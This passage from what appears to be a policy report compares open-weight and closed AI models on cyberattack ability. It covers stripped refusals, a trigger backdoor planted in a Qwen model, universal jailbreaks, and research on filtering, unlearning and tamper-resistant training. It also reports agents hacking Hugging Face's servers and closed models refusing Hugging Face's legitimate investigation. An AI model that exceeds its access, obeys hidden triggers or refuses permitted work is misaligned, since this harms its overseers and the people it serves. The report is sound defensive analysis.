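Other evaluators found GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents, and it completed three at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, says Irregular first saw closed models pass through this stage with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which would make the gap about eight months. In a separate test, Irregular found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about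 80% of the successful runs it examined. It had seen the same in closed models, so remembered code inflates the scores of both open and closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment by Irregular.

Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen tests, mostly on building exploits, so it doesn't depend on any single one (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). In October 2026, GLM-5.3 stood on this index where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

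| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Gap in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | open models in general | 5.7 months |

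Biology is the other field where people fear serious misuse, but the evidence is much more limited. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so the test can't be used to estimate a gap in months. The nearest substitute is CAISI's test of expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% against 79% to 83% for the three closed models. But answering written problems is very different from helping someone through months of laboratory work. Any figure for how long open models will trail in dangerous biology is an extrapolation from other fields.

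### What it costs to use an open model

Open models cost less than closed ones to use and to misuse. AISI calculated the price of a full run in its simulated network from the developers' advertised rates.

| | Claude Opus | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-length network attack | about $85 | about $46 | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

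Low prices partly make up for low reliability, because an attacker can keep trying. Kimi K3 completed the network attack one time in ten. If its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 attempts. Even at the $85 a run that AISI calculated for Opus, 22 attempts would cost $1,870. A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two attempts to pass 90%. On a real network, 21 failed break-ins would probably attract attention. Repetition also doesn't help where the success rate is zero, as it was for Kimi K3 on full exploits.

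Running the largest models privately is harder. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 of them. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, that comes to $60 an hour. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay this, but hardly anyone could run the model on a computer at home.

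Smaller models need much less hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on three of the same chips. In one of the Anthropic tests that Kumari describes, the model combined two already known Chrome flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

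The effective gap is therefore shortest for someone willing to rent from a host, at prices like those AISI used, and longest for someone who insists on a machine nobody else can see.

### Why the true gap may be longer or shorter

Release dates leave out the time a closed model spends inside the company that made it, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The choice of starting date matters a lot for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April but did not put on general sale at that time. The gap starts for a fraudster turned away by a public product when that product goes on sale, while for people who build defences it starts when they first get to use the model. An unreleased model therefore lengthens the gap for defenders only if its developer gives them access.

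Tests can also overstate the lead of closed models. Evaluators usually run an open model as released, while a determined user can build better software around it, train it further or give it more time. AISI made no special effort to do this and thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do. The security firm Semgrep found that the software around a model could matter more than the model itself. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2, given a plain instruction, scored 39% at spotting one common kind of flaw, against 37% for Claude Code, and found flaws for about $0.17 each. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said the biggest differences in its tests came from adding software that pointed the model at the right parts of the code. He also said that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at building exploits, which was fair in early summer but out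 of date by the end of August.

Spending more on each task has a similar effect. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and an open one may not gain as much. But if it gained even half as much, a user willing to pay five times the price could cancel most of the delay. Closed models also improve with a larger budget, so this does not close the gap at equal spending, but an attacker with money can reach the level of earlier closed models sooner than the release dates suggest.

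### What a delay buys

A product safeguard that holds for only a few months can still be useful if defenders use those months to prepare. AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the period when defenders have the strongest closed models and attackers do not yet have an equivalent without safeguards.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and its safeguards work. An open-weight model with the same ability arrives after g months. Defenders start work today and need d months to build and distribute a defence. The safeguards protect people until the defence is ready only if d ≤ g. If d is larger, people are exposed for d − g months.

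Without safeguards on the closed product, attackers would have the ability from the first day, and the exposure would last d months. The safeguards therefore remove g or d months of exposure, whichever is smaller, so they help even when the defence arrives late. The values of d in the following table are invented but plausible, except for the vaccine.

| Defence | Time needed (d) | Exposed if the gap is 4 months | Exposed if the gap is 7 months |
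|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a browser that updates itself | 2 months | none | none |
| Patch for a hospital device that needs an engineer's visit | 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| New vaccine, from genome to first approval | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months |

#### A software patch

To patch a program, somebody must find a flaw, write a change that removes it, and deliver that change to everyone who uses the program. AI has made finding flaws very fast. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about fourteen times the earlier monthly rate, and the fixes were made well within a four-month gap between closed and open models.

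Once a fix is written, there is a second, much shorter race to get it to users before attackers exploit the bug. An open-source browser's code is public, so a skilled reader can see the fix before users receive the update and work out what was wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. By the autumn of 2026 an open-weight model could do this too. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for six Firefox releases, and it produced a working attack on all six, each in 12 to 48 hours and for about $1,000. Visiting a web page was enough for the attack to read files on the visitor's computer.

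The same researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do this to Chrome and failed, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. They warned that stronger models might succeed. Mozilla's 27 October release fixed the flaw the attacks had relied on. Safeguards on closed products therefore no longer delayed attacks on Firefox in this second race, because the model the attackers used was already open. Epoch proposes that software makers shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

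Software that doesn't update automatically has a far larger d. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A gap of four or seven months is long enough for only part of the work on a hospital's equipment, so the priority is to use it on the systems where a break-in would do most harm.

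#### A vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and eleven months later British regulators authorised the first vaccine tested in a large trial. That was extraordinarily fast, and getting doses to most people took much longer. If open models trailed closed ones in biology by as long as they do in hacking, the delay would have covered between a third and two thirds of those eleven months.

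That is the favourable version, because it assumes that the work can start on the day a closed model gains the ability. This is possible with a software flaw, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaw before anybody attacks. But a vaccine maker needs to know which pathogen to protect against, and if someone designs a new one with an open model, nobody knows what it is until people fall ill. For such a threat, d begins after the gap has ended, so the gap gives no head start on the vaccine itself.

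The delay could be used to prepare defences that work against any pathogen, such as stocks of masks, systems for spotting outbreaks early, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Most of these take years, so the gap's only benefit is that an attack seven months later would meet a slightly better prepared health system. A delay of a few months can be long enough to complete the entire defence in software, but not in biology.

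### Early access for defenders

In 2026 the leading closed developers tried to use the delay to give defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to an initiative called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Before Glasswing, Anthropic and Mozilla had used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

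OpenAI, like Anthropic, required organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models. In June it made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and the model outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it limited the model's strongest defensive functions to members of its Daybreak Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

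Such schemes depend on product safeguards, because a company can let hospitals and browser makers use an ability first only if account checks and filters keep everyone else out. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers and defenders get the ability on the same day, apart from any short period of private testing beforehand.

Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Zhipu had one in about four, at least by Anthropic's own measurements, so defenders who planned around that forecast had less time than they thought. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that AI can now find and repair flaws quickly enough and that deploying the repairs is the hard part. The figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities counts only discoveries, and much of the risk depends on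 how many affected machines were still running the old software when GLM-5.3 came out.

People disagree about whether the head start made a difference. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes in favour of open models, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that more than a month later there was little public evidence of change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more incidents but no catastrophe. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his position but admitted to being nervous about it. He noted that a flaw is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit a prepared web page.

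Lambert's evidence is worth taking seriously, but it can't settle what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, defenders had spent months with stronger models and had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox alone. We would expect a quiet September whether the danger had been exaggerated or the preparation had worked. October is just as hard to interpret, because defenders who search harder also disclose more flaws. Figures for actual break-ins, split by whether the victim had installed the available fixes, would be much more informative than either month's headlines.

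## Which safeguards are lost when weights are downloaded

Early access for defenders works only while an operator controls who can use the model. That control also lets the developer of a closed model update, restrict or withdraw it, and see who is using it and for what (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Publishing the weights ends nearly all of this. The main exception is trained refusal, which is included in the download and works until someone changes the weights.

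### Safeguards that stay with the operator

| Safeguard | Does it work on a downloaded copy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Only if the person running the copy wants them | They are separate programs |
| Monitoring | No | The conversations never reach the developer |
| Account bans | No | The copy needs no account |
| Usage limits | No | Only the user's hardware limits use |
| Labels on generated content | Rarely | Most come from the service, and people can remove the rest |
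| Withdrawal of the model | No | The developer cannot delete other people's copies |
| Trained refusal | Yes, at first | It is part of the weights, which anyone can change |

Some developers publish filters for others to run. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language, as The Next Web reported. A bank that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can put such a filter around it and protect its customers fairly well, but a person who downloads the model to get harmful answers will leave the filter out.

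Filters usually judge one message or conversation at a time, while monitoring can detect patterns across weeks of use. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic could detect the misuse and ban the accounts because its system is closed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. With a downloaded model, only the user has a record of the conversations. Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot trace misuse back to its source afterwards.

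A company can ban a person from its service, but the ban has no effect on a copy of the model that the person already has. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a host has an account there, but the host, not the developer, sets the rules and limits.

Labels help other people recognise AI output. They include watermarks, which are patterns hidden in a text or image, and tags stored with the file. Companies usually add them when their service delivers the output, so a model on a private computer can run without them. Tse and colleagues say that people can also remove labelling that a developer built into the weights. Once anyone can make unlabelled images, fact-checkers can't use a missing label to judge whether a picture is real.

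### Why trained refusal is easy to undo

A model acquires most of its knowledge as a base model, before it is trained to refuse requests. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses requests that look harmful, but most of the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove from a model.

A person can undo a model's refusals by changing only how it responds, without teaching it anything about explosives or malware, and this is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified open-weight models, mentions a team that in 2024 removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

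The same study tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified ones with 80.0%. Size made little difference, and some versions with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as versions with 70 billion. According to the study, earlier work found that removing refusals did not lower models' scores on general tests by much. We would expect this if models' refusals are largely separate from their knowledge.

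*Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals is less certain for models as large as the leading ones and can make a model perform worse. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, which limits the work to well-resourced groups. But only one such group has to succeed and publish the result.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them, as do Tse and colleagues. If an insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model on thousands of its old letters to customers, the model learns to write good letters, but probably nothing in the letters reinforces refusing dangerous requests, so the refusals can fade. Combining two models or compressing one to run on smaller machines can have the same effect, according to guidance by Microsoft and Nvidia covered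 in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The model may still do its job as well as before, so the insurer wouldn't notice unless it tested the refusals again.

A company that gets a model from a third party also faces the risk that someone may have already altered the weights. Microsoft and Nvidia advise checking a cryptographic signature, a code that shows whether a file is identical to the one the developer published. Testing how the model behaves isn't enough, as the security firm ProjectDiscovery showed by hiding a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The altered model handed over a project's passwords and keys when a particular trigger appeared. Without the trigger, a tester would have had little reason to suspect anything.

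### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that Hadley runs, has done the most complete public test of models' refusals before and after they are removed. Its first benchmark, in July 2026, covered 27 models. For the second, in October, it tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

Each model was asked 627 questions that a terrorist planning an attack might need answered. These came from just over 200 requests, each worded in three ways, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. The user either said openly that he was a terrorist, presented the request as a clandestine operation, or claimed to be a safety researcher. The score, out of 100, measures how consistently a model refuses, with refusals on more serious subjects counting for more. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific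 answer about a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 of the 134 models failed, 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and only two, both made by Anthropic, passed. Models gave a usable response to just under 2% of requests from users who said they were terrorists and 16.9% from users who said they were researchers, so even intact refusals depend partly on how users describe their purpose.

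CBS News reported that closed and open-weight models scored similarly, while ENTER.CO says the closed ones did better on average. Both may be true if the difference was small. The comparison would also depend on whether the open-weight average included copies with their refusals removed. Tech Against Terrorism had reached the same view as CBS News in July, writing in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) that open versus closed "was not the dividing line".

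Removing the safeguards made a far larger difference. The group tested 13 stripped copies, which are models whose refusals somebody has removed, and all 13 failed. Even models with some of the best refusals in the test were not protected. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 as released and about 3 as a stripped copy. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, had scored 99, but a stripped copy gave a self-declared terrorist 12 suggestions for setting up a fake charity.

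People strip refusals from models so that they will answer, so it is close to true by definition that every stripped copy failed. The fall from 97 to 3 is more informative because it shows how little of a good score is permanent. But the benchmark measures whether a model gives users what they asked for, and the group says it does not measure whether anyone could act on the answer. Llama 3.1 8B is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and some of its answers may be useless or wrong. In the formula, the benchmark shows that refusals will not keep q low, so how high q is depends on what the model can do.

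### How many stripped copies there are

Hugging Face runs the largest public store of open-weight models. Published counts of copies there with safeguards removed range from about 600 to over 29,000, because researchers counted different things at different dates.

| Date | Count | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 | Models whose label names one common way of removing refusals |
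| August 2025 | over 11,000 | Models traced through their links to other models and data |
| October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found by searching for a list of keywords |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | The same narrow label as in 2024 |
| Late September 2026 | over 29,000 | Repositories advertising a model as uncensored or without safeguards |

The first and fourth figures come from Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Only these two use the same definition, so they are the best evidence of growth, which was about tenfold in two years or less. Both leave out copies whose makers removed the refusals in some other way.

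*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found its 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for some 18 terms. One term was "roleplay", which could bring in models made for storytelling, and the researchers kept doubtful cases. The search also misses any model whose maker didn't advertise that its safeguards had been removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) avoided this problem by starting from a small set of known examples and following the links between models, such as which were fine-tuned from which. It found over 11,000, two months before the keyword search was published.

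The September figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism and also depends on how models are advertised, but it uses a broad definition and includes another year of growth. Counting repositories can also inflate the total, because people often publish the same stripped model several times, compressed to different sizes. More than half the models in the October 2025 study were in a format meant for ordinary home computers.

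None of these figures measures how many people use the models. In the October 2025 study, the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so most repositories get few. Hugging Face also counts another download when the same person downloads the model onto a new machine.

The speed of removal matters more to the argument than the total. Stripped copies of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear in 2024 and less than three by 2026, according to Infobae's *Un informe revela que solo 2 de 134 modelos de IA superaron* (2026). Over the summer, Tech Against Terrorism found supposedly stripped copies of an Alibaba model within a day of its release. It ran one on a laptop, and the copy answered requests about explosives and a biological toxin. Built-in refusals may therefore delay a determined person by only a few days if the model is popular enough for somebody else to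 remove them.

Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that a stripped model should not be equated with a harmful one, because refusals also block useful work. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but they mistook its work for an attack and refused, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead. Some people therefore have a good reason to want fewer refusals, and the counts of stripped models include many that nobody intends to misuse, but this does not make refusals harder to remove.

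### Why a release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but existing copies would have kept working.

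At 3 million downloads a month, there would have been about 700,000 in the first week. Some would have been repeats, but the developer would have had no way to reach the people behind the rest. It could publish a corrected version, and those who read the announcement might install it. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread into many products built on it, and that the company behind each product has to choose to adopt the fix.

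The fault in GPT-4o put ordinary users at risk, though they had not misused the model or asked for harmful advice. They were safer because OpenAI could withdraw the update. The power to withdraw a model therefore protects people whom the argument about switching leaves out.

A developer can't correct a release, so it has to find the dangers beforehand. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing. It trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that this copy was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This is a sensible way to test an open model, because developers should expect somebody to remove the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of copies with the refusals removed appeared after the release. They object that OpenAI set its own standard with no outside oversight, and that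 DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models set lower warning thresholds than closed developers do, to allow for the missing controls.

### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that closed models have the same weaknesses. Most of the models in the October benchmark gave at least some help, whether closed or open. The Next Web reported that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's refusals on many different requests. Developers of closed models also often let customers fine-tune them through an online service, and Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have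 weakened safeguards this way.

This reply is right about trained refusal, which is shallow wherever the weights are, but it doesn't apply to the other safeguards. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model has to send the training data to the developer, which can inspect it, test the result and keep its filters running on the answers. The altered weights stay on the developer's computers, so the customer can't publish them. If the developer misses the problem, it can still close the account later. A developer can also patch its service against a jailbreak once it learns of one, but it can't fix a copy of an open model that someone has stripped of its safeguards.

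These powers protect people only if the company uses them. A closed model with poor refusals, no filters and nobody watching the logs gives about as much protection as an open one, and the benchmark suggests that some companies are close to that. In one test, Grok supplied a plan for spreading a hostile story about a group through anonymous accounts. This is a reason to judge closed products one by one, and it weakens the claim that being closed is itself a safeguard.

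### What control remains after release

An integrator that runs a downloaded model can still build every product safeguard in the table for its own customers. Microsoft and Nvidia describe the provider's safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable", which is more accurate than saying they are gone. The cost and responsibility move from the developer to the integrator, and some integrators will build the safeguards badly.

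The developer of an open model also keeps control of any service it runs itself. Moonshot, for example, can monitor and ban customers who pay it for access to Kimi, but it cannot monitor or ban people who download the weights instead.

Stripped copies have been hard to rent. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models at many hosts. Anyone who wanted a stripped model therefore usually had to run it on their own machine or on rented chips. A small model will run on a laptop, but the largest need many data-centre chips, so the stripped models that are easiest to run are also the least capable.

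## Safeguards built to survive changes to the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge they withhold stays in the weights, so a durable safeguard has to act on the knowledge itself. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, try to erase it from a finished model, or confine it to one part of the network and delete that part before release. If any of these works, q falls for the targeted ability, because a person who switches to the open model gets less help even after removing its refusals.

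Researchers test durability as an attacker would, by training the protected model further on the forbidden subject and measuring how much training restores the ability. They usually count this training in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text. Casper and colleagues expect any safeguard to give way after enough training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make that training too burdensome for most people.

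### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Models learn most of their facts during pretraining, so the obvious place to intervene is the pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the biology most relevant to weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public exam on subjects close to dangerous biology but harmless in themselves.

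The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 specialist documents. Nearly 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then check the rest and separate dangerous biology from ordinary science with a similar vocabulary. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model.

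The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main 500-billion-token stretch of training it skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had caught, 8.4% of the total. Some of that was harmless science, but the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models did no better than chance on dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

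The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on specialist biology text for 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens, but the models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. An insurer that fine-tunes such a model on its old letters would not accidentally remove the protection, as it might with trained refusals.

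Ten thousand steps was more than earlier studies had tried, but it is a small obstacle. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be much harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The harmless WMDP texts and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge is harder to come by. The difficulty of getting this material protects best against people without biological training, who are also most likely to need a model's help. A well-funded group with its own biologists could overcome it and publish the retrained model.

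#### Filtering word by word

Filtering whole documents throws away good text and can miss short passages in otherwise harmless ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words). In one version the model still saw the flagged tokens, and in another it saw a blank marker in their place. Neither version trained the model to predict those tokens.

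The models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related biology. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. If training the filtered model had taken 70 days, an unfiltered one on the same machines would have reached its level in medicine in about 14 minutes. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect. The matching unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power, or a little over two days in this example.

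The token-filtered model did about as well as random guessing on medical exam questions. It was also ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford found that training the filtered models to refuse medical questions worked better than training an unfiltered one to do so, despite the concern that a model ignorant of a subject may not recognise the questions it should refuse.

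The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the open-weight models that worry people are far larger. But 1.8 billion parameters is less than a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

### Where filtering falls short

OpenAI's own attempt at filtering had little visible effect. For gpt-oss, the company reused the weapons filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's study of the release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After the researchers trained both to stop refusing, the models did about equally well on biology.

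The filtering probably made little difference because OpenAI halved the material instead of removing it. *Deep Ignorance* dropped every document that its word search caught, while gpt-oss still learned from half the text in those datasets, and additional similar text usually teaches a model less than the first batch. The researchers drew the mildly reassuring conclusion that if the missing half made so little difference, an attacker would not gain much quickly by putting it back. Casper and colleagues take the case as a sign that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it, and they complain that developers often don't report how much data they filtered.

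A filtered model can also still use information that someone gives it, since filtering removes facts but not the ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers point out that the model adds little in those cases, because the person could have run the same search without it. This is persuasive for single facts but less so for a long project, where much of the help would lie in combining many papers and noticing mistakes. The test did not measure those skills, because its questions became trivial once the model had the abstract.

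An operator of a closed product can make use of this weakness. It could train a filtered model and give only vetted laboratories a version connected to a database of dangerous biology. The public would get the same model without the database.

Some harms do not depend on special knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science can produce durable safeguards, but filtering out simple tendencies, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, does not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency needs no particular fact and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. A developer cannot filter out the ability to write a fraudulent letter, because it is the same as the ability to write a persuasive one, so filtering leaves q unchanged for fraud and spam.

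Models may acquire dangerous abilities from harmless-looking text, as they did in Anthropic's distillation experiments. A filter that checks each document for forbidden subjects would miss such text. The published filtering studies used small models with weak reasoning, so they can't show how much a model with strong reasoning could work out from ordinary biology.

Filtering for weapons knowledge is also not standard practice. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. That filtering can be limited, however. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future. Someone looking for dangerous help will choose the most useful model available, so a filter on one open-weight model lowers q only if no equally capable open model has learned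 the missing material.

### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability afterward may have to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning methods instead try to remove the ability from the finished model. The developer collects one set of text to forget and another to keep, then trains the model to do worse on the first without doing worse on the second. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in text on the subject to be forgotten.

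Unlearning usually hides a model's knowledge without destroying it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour over existing abilities, and that a little more training on the right subject removes the layer.

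In circuit breaking, the developer trains small add-on weights that scramble the network's internal signals for harmful text and leave them unchanged for harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose it as the main method to compare with filtering because earlier comparisons had found it the hardest to undo. Unlike filtering, it kept the model from using dangerous information even when the answer was in the text the model was given. But even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective. Filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone, though no combination worked when the team both supplied the information and trained the model further.

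The same team tried teaching false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. It had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training. This did not help, and in many cases the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject went up. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

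#### Rehearsing the attack

Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on a model to prepare it for real ones. The best-known method, TAR, runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the model's original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. It repeats this many times with different simulated attacks, until harmful training makes only slow progress. Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model.

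Defences added after training have generally lasted between a few dozen and several hundred steps, compared with 10,000 for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of computing power and had damaged the model's fluency and other abilities in earlier tests. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *TamperBench* (2026) found that several such defences fail, in some cases against attacks that required fewer resources than the designers had prepared for.

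Claims of success in this field have been hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measure of harm. *TamperBench* offers a shared set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models. This makes results easier to compare, but a defence that survives every attack in the set may still fail against one that nobody included, and an attacker who has the weights can keep trying in private for as long as they like.

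### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Both filtering and unlearning leave the developer with one model that either has an ability or lacks it. Modular training aims to produce a model with removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a version called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

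Each layer of a standard language model has a large processing block. GRAM adds much smaller blocks beside it, one for each risky subject.

1. The developer labels the training text by subject, for example as general text, virology or nuclear physics.
2. When the model trains on general text, the software updates the main network. Now and then it also switches on one of the small blocks at random, so that the main network learns to work with or without them.
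3. When the model trains on virology, the software switches on the virology block and always updates it. It updates the main network only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology collects in the small block.
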